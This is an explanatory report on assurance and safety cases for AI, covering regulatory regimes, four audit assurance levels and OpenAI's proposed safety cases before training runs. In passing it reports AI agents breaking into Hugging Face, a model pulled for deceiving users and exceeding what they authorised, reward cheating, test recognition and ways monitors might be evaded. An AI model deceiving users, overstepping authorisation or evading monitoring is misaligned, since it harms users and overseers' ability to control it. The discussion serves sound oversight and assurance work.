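Most existing rules for trained systems focus on the component and its development. AMLAS, published by University of York researchers in 2021, is a step-by-step method for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. EASA, the European aviation regulator, proposed a process called learning assurance in a concept paper, now in its second edition (2024). The FDA, the US medical device regulator, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and a separate EU code of practice covers the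 most capable general-purpose models.

| | Training | Data | Stress | Failure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Developers justify the type of model and log its development | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Tests against robustness requirements | A log of errors and their effect on the wider system | No right of access for outsiders |
| EASA's concept paper | Developers plan and document the learning process | Representative of the defined operating conditions | Tests of stability and unusual conditions | A safety assessment and monitoring in operation | The regulator reviews evidence before approval |
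| FDA draft guidance | A description of the model and its development | Sources, labelling and match with intended patients | Results for patient subgroups | Risk analysis, including users' misunderstandings, and a monitoring plan | The regulator reviews the manufacturer's submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documents on design and training | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Robustness to errors and attacks | Risk management, human oversight and incident reports | Authorities can obtain documents and data, and sometimes source code |
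| EU code of practice | A report on the model for the AI Office | Documents on sources and selection | Evaluations that try hard to bring out dangerous abilities | Analysis of severe risks and incident reports | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators |

These regimes differ greatly in how binding they are. AMLAS is a voluntary method, and the EASA paper and the FDA draft are guidance. Signing the EU code is also voluntary, though it gives companies a convenient way to show that they meet their legal duties. The AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply, and developers of many of those systems will check their own compliance.

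AMLAS is the only one of the five built around an assurance case. The others mostly specify what evidence to produce, so a developer could supply every document without explaining why together they show that the system is acceptably safe. The aviation and medical regulators partly make up for this because they judge one product for a stated purpose. The FAA goes further, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, by certifying only aircraft, engines and propellers and assessing software as part of a specific aircraft. To handle updates, the FDA usefully lets a manufacturer ask it to authorise planned changes in advance, together with the tests that each new version must pass.

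Bloomfield and Rushby mention that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, also endorses guards, which are conventional components that surround complex ones and check them during flight.

General-purpose models have no single product or purpose for a regulator to judge, so their developers mostly write their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the EU Act. It covers released models, but it covers internal ones, such as those running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, only when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

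American companies have also made voluntary promises. Six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. OpenAI presents its agreements with Apollo and the other evaluators as fulfilling the accord, a claim thezvi considers plausible. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's abilities.

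### Four levels of audit

The accord's promise of an outside auditor could cover very different audits, since one auditor might spend three weeks sending prompts and another might spend three years reading a company's internal messages. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues would let readers judge how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an assessor can see.

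| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; prompts, several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
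| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitors or hardware; several parties working together to deceive |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | Well-studied cryptography | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

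Each level supports a different kind of conclusion. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. After AAL-2, they might confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release rules. Only at AAL-3 could they say that they knew about every large training run.

Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company, so money isn't the main obstacle to the upper levels. AAL-3 requires auditors to account for how a company uses its computing power, which is technically difficult, and to verify which data produced each model. The existing method for verifying training data can't find small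 additions and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. One system for testing inside secure enclaves has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use. AAL-4 adds checks for tampering with the chips.

The upper levels also need institutions that don't exist yet. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors would work for years, someone other than the audited company would pay them, and an oversight body would inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

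Apollo's work at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and its access to training data and staff. But it covers only four claims about one kind of risk, so it can't support AAL-2 confidence in the company as a whole. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Safety cases before training continues

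Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into service, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. But a model can do damage before anyone deploys it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in the same period and warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

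On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

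The documents would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would repair training tasks that reward cheating. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would have to stop at a set threshold. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. Staff would use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit.

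卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how decisions would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
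4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

The last step is the rule about voided cases from the hospital example. The proposal also partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 complaint that AI companies' frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself. Containment and monitoring are both guards, but they differ in how well anyone can assure them. Engineers can use conventional methods to check that a computer cluster has no internet connection, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning needs AI to understand that reasoning.

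The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has since gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's behaviour, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

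In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would welcome the full list of measures but doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a list of risks covers only what its writers thought of. He also wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

OpenAI has proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold of ability. OpenAI left open who would enforce this. Its proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published perplexity scores for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders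 can't verify them, so assurance that starts from them would not be credible to a sceptic.

### Can a safety case be more than paperwork?

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that their work had become a paperwork exercise. Critics fear that safety cases for AI could become the same. A developer that wants to release a model will look for evidence that it is safe, and a structured argument can make a one-sided selection of evidence look thorough.

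Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. One of their remedies is to ask how much each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. In the hospital example, suppose the case includes a survey in which nurses say they like the filter. They would probably like the quieter ward whether or not the filter was holding back urgent alarms, so the survey adds almost nothing. The test result, however, strongly favours a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 100, provided that the labels are right. The filter would hold back at most one of 1,200 urgent alarms about 66 per cent of the time at the lower rate, but less than 0.01 per cent of the time at the higher rate.

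They also recommend counter-cases, in which someone makes the strongest possible case that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissent report is a version of this and should catch some errors, but a colleague of the training team writes it and executives of the same company judge it. OpenAI has shown some willingness to act on bad news. It cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests found that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. That decision became public on the same day as the guidelines, so it is evidence about the company's judgement at the time, not about the new process.

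An outside reviewer can check what changed in response to the doubts. In the hospital's case, engineers moved the oxygen rule to another device because of one doubt, staff changed their monthly check because of another, and a third remained open for anyone to see. If every doubt in a long safety case was answered without changing the system, the tests or the claim, the reviewer should suspect that the writers chose only doubts they could already answer.
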